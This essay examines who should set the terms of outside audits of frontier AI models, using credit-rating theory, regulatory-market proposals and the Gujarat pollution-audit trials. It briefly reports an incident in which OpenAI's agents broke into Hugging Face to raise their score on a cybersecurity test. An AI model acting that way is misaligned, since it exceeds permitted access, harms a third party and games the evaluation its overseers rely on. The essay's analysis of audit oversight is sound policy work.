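# Who should write the terms of AI audits: frontier labs, industry bodies or governments

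## What an AI audit is and which terms have to be written

In an AI audit, an outside examiner assesses an AI model, or the company that develops it, against written criteria and states a conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the labs that develop the most capable ("frontier") models, promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. No common rules specified who these evaluators would be, what they could see, which result would count as a pass or what they could publish. Labs, evaluators and governments have argued since then over who should write such rules.

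Governments' first tests of frontier models were voluntary for the labs. In 2023 Britain and the United States announced the institutes that are now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, known as CAISI until it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Labs gave them models to test before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI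 paused training its models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak to staff directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*.

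Amodei compared these embedded evaluators with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Both have a desk and a badge, but a supervisor's powers come from a statute and the bank cannot pick its supervisor, while Anthropic's evaluators would have only the powers Anthropic granted them. A voluntary White House Accord followed on 29 September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged those agreements weaker than Altman's pledge. By 30 November Amodei was proposing that legislation provide for embedded evaluators and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

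### Internal testing, outside evaluation and audit

Most testing of frontier models takes place inside the labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs, described the usual process in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams assess what a model can do, then the safeguards against misuse, and the developer may bring in outsiders at the times and depths it thinks most informative. Labs publish some of the results in "system cards", reports that accompany a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that these often give little detail on how the lab reached its results.

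An outside evaluation is a measurement carried out by someone other than the lab. Apart from the two government bodies, the best-known evaluators are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or work against them covertly. OpenAI also counts two looser arrangements as external testing: reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. In later guidance, OpenAI asked evaluators to state which claim a test addresses. A test may check whether a model has some ability, check whether a safeguard withstands attack, or compare several models under equal conditions. The difference matters for a verdict because a model can score low on dangerous abilities and still have safeguards that a determined user could break.

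Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Their definition of a frontier AI audit also requires deep access to non-public information. While an evaluator can report what share of hacking tasks a model completed, an auditor has to judge whether that share is acceptable and whether the lab did what its own policy required. Somebody must therefore define "acceptable" in writing beforehand.

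An audit is more trustworthy the less the auditor has to rely on the lab's word. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels on this basis. The lowest matches the best current practice. They want the leading labs to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on company statements. At the highest level auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. UK AISI is more cautious about verdicts and considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. On that view, an auditor in 2026 can credibly say that a lab followed a stated procedure, but a claim that a model will do no harm would be much less credible.

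### The terms of an audit

The first term to settle is who chooses the evaluator. At present the labs do, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR noted that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. The choice affects the verdict even when everyone is honest, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, while the research lab Goodfire analyses their internal workings. A lab that hires only one of them will not hear about the faults the other would find. Where several evaluators offer the same service, a lab can also choose the one it expects to be most lenient, a practice known as opinion shopping.

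Payment gives the evaluator a stake in the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to evaluators who depend on one lab's contracts, hold its shares or later take jobs there. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An evaluator paid from a pool could fail a model without losing the fee, but could still lose access to the lab's models. METR says that working with unreleased models and using the labs' products for free give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although it says it takes no other payment from AI companies.

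The terms must also set the audit's scope, which may be a single model or the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how its managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component and drawing conclusions about the organisation. For example, in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, before any customer was involved, so an auditor who examined only products on sale could have given OpenAI a clean report that same month.

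An auditor's access can range from the public product to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), training records, internal test results and conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to people. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the July breach and got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete record.

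Evaluators also need to keep some information secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that test questions must stay hidden from the developer, because a model that has seen them in training can score well even though the test no longer measures anything. Close access also carries a social risk. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among the staff was a recipe for "cultural capture", by which she meant that they would come to see things as the company does.

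The criteria state what the auditor checks, and the pass mark is the result at which a model or practice counts as acceptable. A model that refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack passes if the mark is 95 and fails if it is 99. The result also depends on which document the auditor uses. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, observed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that it takes seriously. An auditor could find that Anthropic complies with the first document but breaches the second. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set measures and criteria themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.

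A clean audit result means less when the auditors had too little time or too few staff. A few days of testing may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding none in that time is poor evidence that it lacks one. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release, but SecureBio got four. It cut the scope of its work to fit the time available. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the three researchers who examined the July breach had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. Chiodo holds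 that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand.

The public judges a lab by the published report, so a lab that can redact the report partly controls that judgment. If an evaluator finds that a safeguard failed in three situations and the lab removes two of them as trade secrets, readers will think the failure was isolated. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after the pledges. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought no approval rights over full reports. Labs may influence a report even without a veto. METR and Redwood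 stood by their findings on the July breach, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

The last term to write is what happens after a bad finding. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless somebody can compel it to fix the faults they find. The consequences of a fail can also influence the verdict. If a fail would stop the launch of a valuable product, the lab has a strong motive to dispute the criteria, prepare the model for the test or pressure the evaluator. An evaluator can report a fail freely when it has no consequences for the lab, but the lab can then ignore it. People who work on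 the question disagree about which danger is greater. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, argues that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show, while Matt O'Shaughnessy, a colleague of Bogen's, warns that organisations do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

### Four possible authors

A single lab can write the terms into its contract with an evaluator, which is how most terms in force in 2026 were set. The best argument for this approach is that the lab knows its own systems better than anyone else and can give evaluators access at once. Amodei made a similar argument about speed in September, when he wrote that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The weakness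 is the lab's bargaining power over the evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and outsiders rarely see the contracts.

An industry body could hold competitors to the same terms, so that a strict lab is not at a disadvantage to a lax one, and it could draw on the labs' own engineers to write them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. By mid-September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment and whose members would be the companies its terms are meant to restrain.

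Evaluators and independent researchers know from practice what a sound test requires, and they have no frontier model to sell. In a public letter in September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also have an interest in the outcome, though a smaller one, because rules that require more outside testing bring evaluators more work.

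Only the state can compel an unwilling lab, and it answers to the people who bear the risk. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for third-party evaluators. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI expects such guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Even Amodei wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But state control does not guarantee public rules. Fortune (2026) reports that in early summer 2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency.

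Different bodies can also write different terms. Brundage and colleagues would have private firms and nonprofits conduct the audits, and a separate nonprofit, an "auditor of auditors", oversee them. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval.

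## What economic and regulatory theory predicts

When a lab can choose among several evaluators, the published verdict can be too favourable even if every evaluator reports honestly. Economists studied this problem in credit ratings after 2007, when many securities with the highest grade collapsed. A company that sells bonds pays a rating agency to grade the risk of default, much as a lab pays an evaluator to assess a model, and both the company and the lab want a good result. Regulatory theorists have also made a case against public rules, which can go out of date or come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain.

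### Opinion shopping among honest evaluators

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled a seller who sees several ratings of an asset and discloses only the most favourable one before auctioning it. The agencies in the model rate truthfully. The seller gains little from collecting several ratings of a simple asset, because they are nearly alike, but gains more when the asset is complex and the ratings differ more.

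Frontier models resemble complex assets in that two competent teams can disagree about the same model without either being at fault. This can happen because evaluators set different tasks, have different amounts of time and try different ways of getting a model to show what it can do.

An example with invented numbers shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose that a model's true risk is half a standard deviation above the permitted limit, where the standard deviation measures how widely evaluators' results scatter around the truth. Evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. An evaluator passes the model if the measured risk is at or below the limit, which requires an error of at least half a standard deviation in the lab's favour. A single assigned evaluator therefore wrongly passes the model 31% of the time (Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, where Φ is the cumulative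 standard normal distribution).

If the lab commissions three reports and publishes the best, it gets a pass unless all three evaluators fail the model. The probability that all three fail it is 0.69³ = 0.33, so the lab gets a pass 67% of the time. With five reports, it gets a pass 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), even though nobody has lied and the published report is genuine.

The bias comes from hiding the other reports. If the lab had to publish all three and readers averaged the measurements, the errors would partly cancel, and the average would fall below the limit only 19% of the time. Hiring more evaluators therefore makes the public better informed if the lab publishes every report, but has the opposite effect if it publishes only the best. The table gives the probability that readers see a pass.

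| Number of reports | Best report only, independent errors | Best report only, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Average of all reports, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 5 | 84% | 65% | 13% |

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators who draw on the same public test questions, or rely on the same information from the lab, tend to err in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of three reports is a pass 54% of the time. If the errors were identical, the figure would stay at 31% however many evaluators the lab hired.

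The result also depends on how close the model is to the limit. For a model two standard deviations above it, a single evaluator gives a pass 2% of the time, and at least one of three does so 7% of the time, so shopping seldom gets a plainly dangerous model a pass. If the true risk is half a standard deviation below the limit, a single evaluator wrongly fails the model 31% of the time, but all three do so only 3% of the time. This reduction in wrongful failures is a fair argument for letting a lab seek a second opinion, provided that it also publishes the first.

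Disclosure does not stop a lab from hiring an evaluator it already knows is lenient, because there is then no unfavourable report to disclose. Only a rule that takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab prevents this. One example is the random assignment of auditors, which economists tested on polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### Evaluators who depend on the fee

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and the agency receives a signal that is right more often than chance. The agency then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. An agency that gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults loses reputation and with it future income. It inflates the rating whenever the fee is worth more than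 the expected loss of reputation. Some investors understand this incentive, while "trusting" investors take every rating at face value.

For a broad range of values in the model, two competing agencies produced a less efficient market than a monopoly. Two ratings contain more information than one, but the issuer could show trusting investors whichever was better, and this harm outweighed the benefit of the extra information. Ratings inflation also increased in good times, when few investments fail and an agency is unlikely to be caught (data on mortgage securities fit this prediction). Agencies also gave more generous ratings to large and repeat clients.

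These conditions are common in AI evaluation. A few labs buy most of the work, so each is a large repeat client. Reputation is probably a weaker check on AI evaluators than on credit rating agencies, because a default is public, whereas a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may stay unknown until somebody uses it. Some evaluators, such as METR, depend on the labs for access rather than income, so the fee assumption fits them less well, but the fear of losing access can have the same effect as the fear of losing a fee.

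Bolton and colleagues considered three remedies. If the issuer pays before it knows the rating, the agency no longer has a reason to inflate it. The issuer could still hide a bad rating, so the agency must also disclose every rating that an issuer has paid for. With both rules, the model reaches the best outcome that the agencies' information allows. But an agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, and if nobody can observe its effort, its ratings become worthless. Bolton and colleagues therefore also wanted someone to oversee the agencies' methods.

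The last point matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool. A pool would not ensure that the evaluator spends enough time or uses good tests, so somebody would have to check samples of the work. A simpler rule, also from the model, is to make every issuer buy ratings from both agencies. For frontier AI, this would mean that every AI model needs reports from at least two evaluators and that the lab cannot drop any of them.

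All these remedies work only if the client cannot waive them. A lab could promise to disclose every report, but it would be most tempted to break the promise when a report is bad, and outsiders would not know that the report existed. The theory therefore gives a strong reason not to let a single lab control the choice of auditor, the auditor's pay or the publication of reports, but it offers much less guidance on who should design the tests.

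### What labs know and governments do not

Labs know their own systems best. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, advanced largely inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments have a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures and regulators struggle to translate legal goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough top engineers, and expect that engineers on a public payroll would have little incentive to invent new methods.

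Jack Clark works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in this argument, but he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield are just as critical of leaving matters to industry. Decisions about AI often weigh gains for some people against risks to others. Engineers have no special authority over such choices, and Hadfield and Clark see a "democratic deficit" when companies or technical committees make them. They cite an international standard on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures for a harm that courts judge through case law on discrimination. The labs' knowledge is thus a good reason to involve them in designing tests, but it gives them no special authority to set the pass mark, which decides how much risk the public should bear.

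Public rules also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to laws and bills that applied only to models above a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. Developers then began to build "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a further stage of training after the main one. These models were plainly at the frontier but would have fallen below many of the thresholds. A fixed threshold also covers more small firms as the technology gets cheaper. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. His example is a good argument against writing technical numbers into a statute, but a legislature can avoid the problem by telling an agency to update them.

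International rules can take longer still. Hadfield and Clark describe an effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, largely because governments could not coordinate changes to their laws.

China has moved faster. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a state standards body had turned them into numerical tests. Developers must assemble one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second. So a government can write a precise pass mark within about a year. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality of the systems.

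Another problem with a precise, public test is that a developer can train its model to pass it. A developer that assembles the questions itself could teach the model to refuse those 500 and leave it just as willing to answer similar requests in other words. Issuers of securities behave the same way in a model by Bolton and colleagues. After a bad rating, an issuer repackages the investment so that the safer part just meets the requirement for a good one, which misleads trusting investors and adds nothing of value. Training for a safety test can do some good, since a model that has learned to refuse the test questions may also refuse related ones, but the score then overstates the improvement. The usual defence is to publish what a test covers and keep the questions secret, which a public body can do as well as a private evaluator.

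### Regulatory capture

A regulator can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. Bribery is the crudest route, but Hadfield and Clark also list lobbying and campaign finance, professional networks that regulators share with the industry, and the regulator's dependence on companies for information. The last two can work without any money changing hands, much like the "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards fears for auditors who sit among a lab's staff.

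Government testers of frontier AI are exposed to capture because they need the labs' cooperation to understand the models. Capture of a public body can also do more damage than capture of one evaluator, since a weak public rule applies to every lab. This risk justifies safeguards for the public body, such as published reasons for its decisions and sources of information that do not depend on the labs, but it is a poor reason to leave the terms to the industry. A body whose members are labs represents their interests from the start, whereas a public regulator at least has a duty to someone else, and legislators or courts can hold it to that duty.

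### Shared blind spots

A common standard makes it harder for labs to shop for a lenient verdict, but if its tests have a gap, every lab has the same gap. Suppose five labs' models all contain the same hazard, and any one battery of tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five labs use the same battery, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the hazard. If each lab uses its own battery, and the batteries err independently, the chance that all five miss it falls to 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, but the chance that at least one misses it rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On average, the tests miss the hazard in one model out of five under either arrangement, so the choice affects only whether the misses occur together.

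Which arrangement is safer depends on how many models must have a fault before it causes serious harm. If one released model is enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the 67% figure matters most and the common battery is better. Separate batteries are better for a fault that is tolerable in one model but disastrous in all of them. For example, a shared fault might let an attacker disable every AI system that hospitals use, leaving them no other supplier to switch to.

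Labs could avoid much of this trade-off by sharing what they find. When each lab's model is tested with a different battery, at least one battery detects the hazard 99.97% of the time. If that lab's evaluator has to warn the other labs, they can look for the hazard before release. Ball observes that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange such information directly, so a government or a private oversight body would have to pass it on. Another solution is to run all five batteries on every model, but that would cost about five times as much and raise more false alarms. If each battery wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 23% of the time.

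The 0.03% figure is almost certainly too optimistic, because real evaluators read the same research and often use similar methods, so a hazard that nobody has thought of will escape all of them. Independence between evaluators makes a second battery of tests worth running, but it also gives a lab more varied verdicts to choose from. Rules on access, payment and publication can apply to every lab without creating a common gap in the tests, because they leave evaluators free to test in different ways. A standard that prescribes the tests themselves and discourages any others risks creating such a gap.

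### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark proposed a system called regulatory markets, which divides the work of regulation between governments and private regulators. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses the regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, and can switch. The regulators write the detailed requirements, invent ways of checking compliance and can impose fines if the government authorises this. They compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on how strict they are, because any regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcomes loses its licence.

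Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government first announces a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It appoints an expert group to judge whether the methods of a company applying for a license give high confidence that a model will not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group re-examines licensed companies, often at first, and adds more specific requirements or measures to this general principle as knowledge improves. A red-teaming company could then change its tests overnight without changing the public goal.

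Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that submit to a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Asked for a working example, he named London's Alternative Investment Market, according to *Liability for misuse of models*, a discussion of his proposal on the forum LessWrong. To list its shares there, a company must hire a "nominated adviser", one of several competing firms, to check that it meets the admission rules, oversee it and report breaches to the exchange. Ball wrote his proposal as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for oversight by licensed private bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations. California's verification law draws on the same idea.

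The main objection is that competition will reward leniency. A developer pays its regulator and can switch to another, so a strict regulator may lose customers to a lax one, as in the market for credit ratings. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that letting developers choose their own certifiers creates a conflict of interest. He would require them to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own capital if it underestimates a risk, though this incentive to be accurate weakens for catastrophes large enough to bankrupt it.

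An article in Lawfare describes a race to the bottom on safety among the labs and proposes a single self-regulatory organisation with compulsory membership, whose rules would need government approval. Labs could not leave for a more lenient body, but they would all depend on this one's judgment, so anything it overlooked could be missed at every lab.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tests regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, which models how players gradually copy the most successful strategies. Private regulators first decide whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely or save time by skipping precautions. Good methods cost more than regulators can recover from their clients, so without government help regulators choose poor ones. This happens even though the model assigns companies to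 regulators, so companies cannot seek out a lenient one. A flat subsidy does not change the regulators' choice, because those with poor methods receive it too.

In this model, the outcome depends heavily on what the government pays regulators for. A bounty for each unsafe company caught discourages regulators from investing, because companies behave well when they face a good regulator, which then has nobody to catch and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government always pays the regulator unless it failed to detect unsafe behaviour that it should have found. With these payments, the market in the model balanced safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation did. The payments work only if the government can discover what the regulator missed.

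Supporters of regulatory markets answer the charge of leniency by pointing to the government's licensing power. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that only a government can license overseers and revoke their licences, and that this power separates accredited oversight from self-regulation. Fathom also argues that competing verifiers would produce a "race to the top", because developers with good practices would gain a market advantage. That requires customers who can tell a strict certificate from a lax one. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the trusting investors could not make that distinction and overpaid.

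A government's threat to withdraw a private regulator's licence is most credible where results are easy to count. It can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and withdraw the licence of the worst. It has no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic, which may happen once or never. In the bioweapons example, the expert group must therefore judge the regulators by their methods, so the government needs much of the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

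There are also few frontier labs, and Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. If only two regulators exist, withdrawing one's licence leaves a monopoly, so officials may hesitate to do it. They also cite warnings from two other industries. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before 2008, and oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification was badly underfunded. They write that a regulatory market "cannot fix a lack of political will to regulate the technology industry".

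## What field and laboratory experiments on auditors found

If auditors report too favourably because their clients pick and pay them, their reports should become more accurate when somebody else does both. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year randomised trial on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The researchers worked with the state's Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants and can order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off.

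### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because the board's own inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, for about a day each, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the board a report.

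The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though the formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the board every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the trial's funder, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

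The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed in the old system for 2009 and 2010, and 233 moved to a new one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that did not audit any of these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

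Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, where the results had no consequences for the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
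| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. The re-checks did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or if the state had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up figures.

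Plants knew when auditors would visit, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off before the re-check. That would not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, and it does not explain why the gap between audit and re-check readings shrank under the new system, where plants also knew the dates.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms joining the new system. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each firm's figures with the re-checks, because there were fewer readings (p = 0.12).

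About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution did not change measurably. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, though that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the board. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they believe those readings were genuine.

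### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each separately. They have some indirect evidence on pay for accuracy, which began in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison was not randomised, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. Re-checks also seem to have mattered, because auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after somebody had recently re-checked their work.

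The higher fee, almost double the old price, seems unlikely to explain the result. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while their average payment rose by only 21,000. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income throughout, yet they reported more favourably on the plants that had hired them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept money from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business despite the re-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements. If they are right, a central pool for paying AI evaluators may achieve little as long as the labs still choose the evaluators.

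The same public legal limits and measurement methods applied to both groups, so the trial cannot show whether a company, an industry body or a government writes better criteria. But the old system shows that public criteria are not enough. The state set the pass mark, the auditors' qualifications and the penalties for cheating, and auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as within the limit. A law that sets a common pass mark for AI models but lets each lab hire its own auditor could fail in the same way.

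The researchers ran the assignment and raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial does not show that a government must choose the auditors. An industry body could do the same if its members had to accept the auditor it assigned, as the board required of the plants in Gujarat. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funded the trial, reported that the board was changing its regulations, in response, to make audits independent.

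### Random inspections and expert judgement

In the same years the economists tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at half of the plants in the trial and allocated the extra visits at random. The trial covered 960 plants, including those in the audit trial, according to a supplement to the paper. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections were part of the experiment. Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others. Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also tested a letter reminding plants of their legal obligations, but it had no significant effect.

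The extra inspections probably achieved little because they were assigned at random and often missed the extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues found that when the board chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection imposed about half as much cost on a plant in the group with extra random visits as in the other group, because random visits reached extreme polluters less often. They also simulated removing the board's freedom to choose, and in the simulation its targeted inspections led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random ones. The trial did not measure that figure directly, so it is only as reliable as the model behind it.

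Officials also had to judge whether a plant had done enough after an inspection. The supplement describes one plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment within weeks. After two more inspections, the board ordered it to close again. The board lifted that order in June 2009, after the plant changed its production process. A rule that accepted any new equipment as proof of compliance would have ended the case in January.

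These results support letting experts decide where to look and how to follow up, but not letting them move the pass mark, because the inspectors could not change the legal limit. An AI standard could fix the pass mark for every lab and let evaluators concentrate on the models, safeguards or teams that worry them most. In Gujarat a public regulator had this freedom, so the trial gives no reason to let a lab decide what its auditors examine.

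Random selection helped in the audit trial because plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor. It had the opposite effect in the inspection trial because it prevented the board from using what it knew about the plants. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Auditors who believe their own verdicts

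The Gujarat auditors who invented readings presumably knew they were doing so, but people who try to be fair can also favour the side that hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm to judge five hypothetical cases. In each case, a company had proposed an accounting treatment for something the rules did not clearly cover. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in the company.

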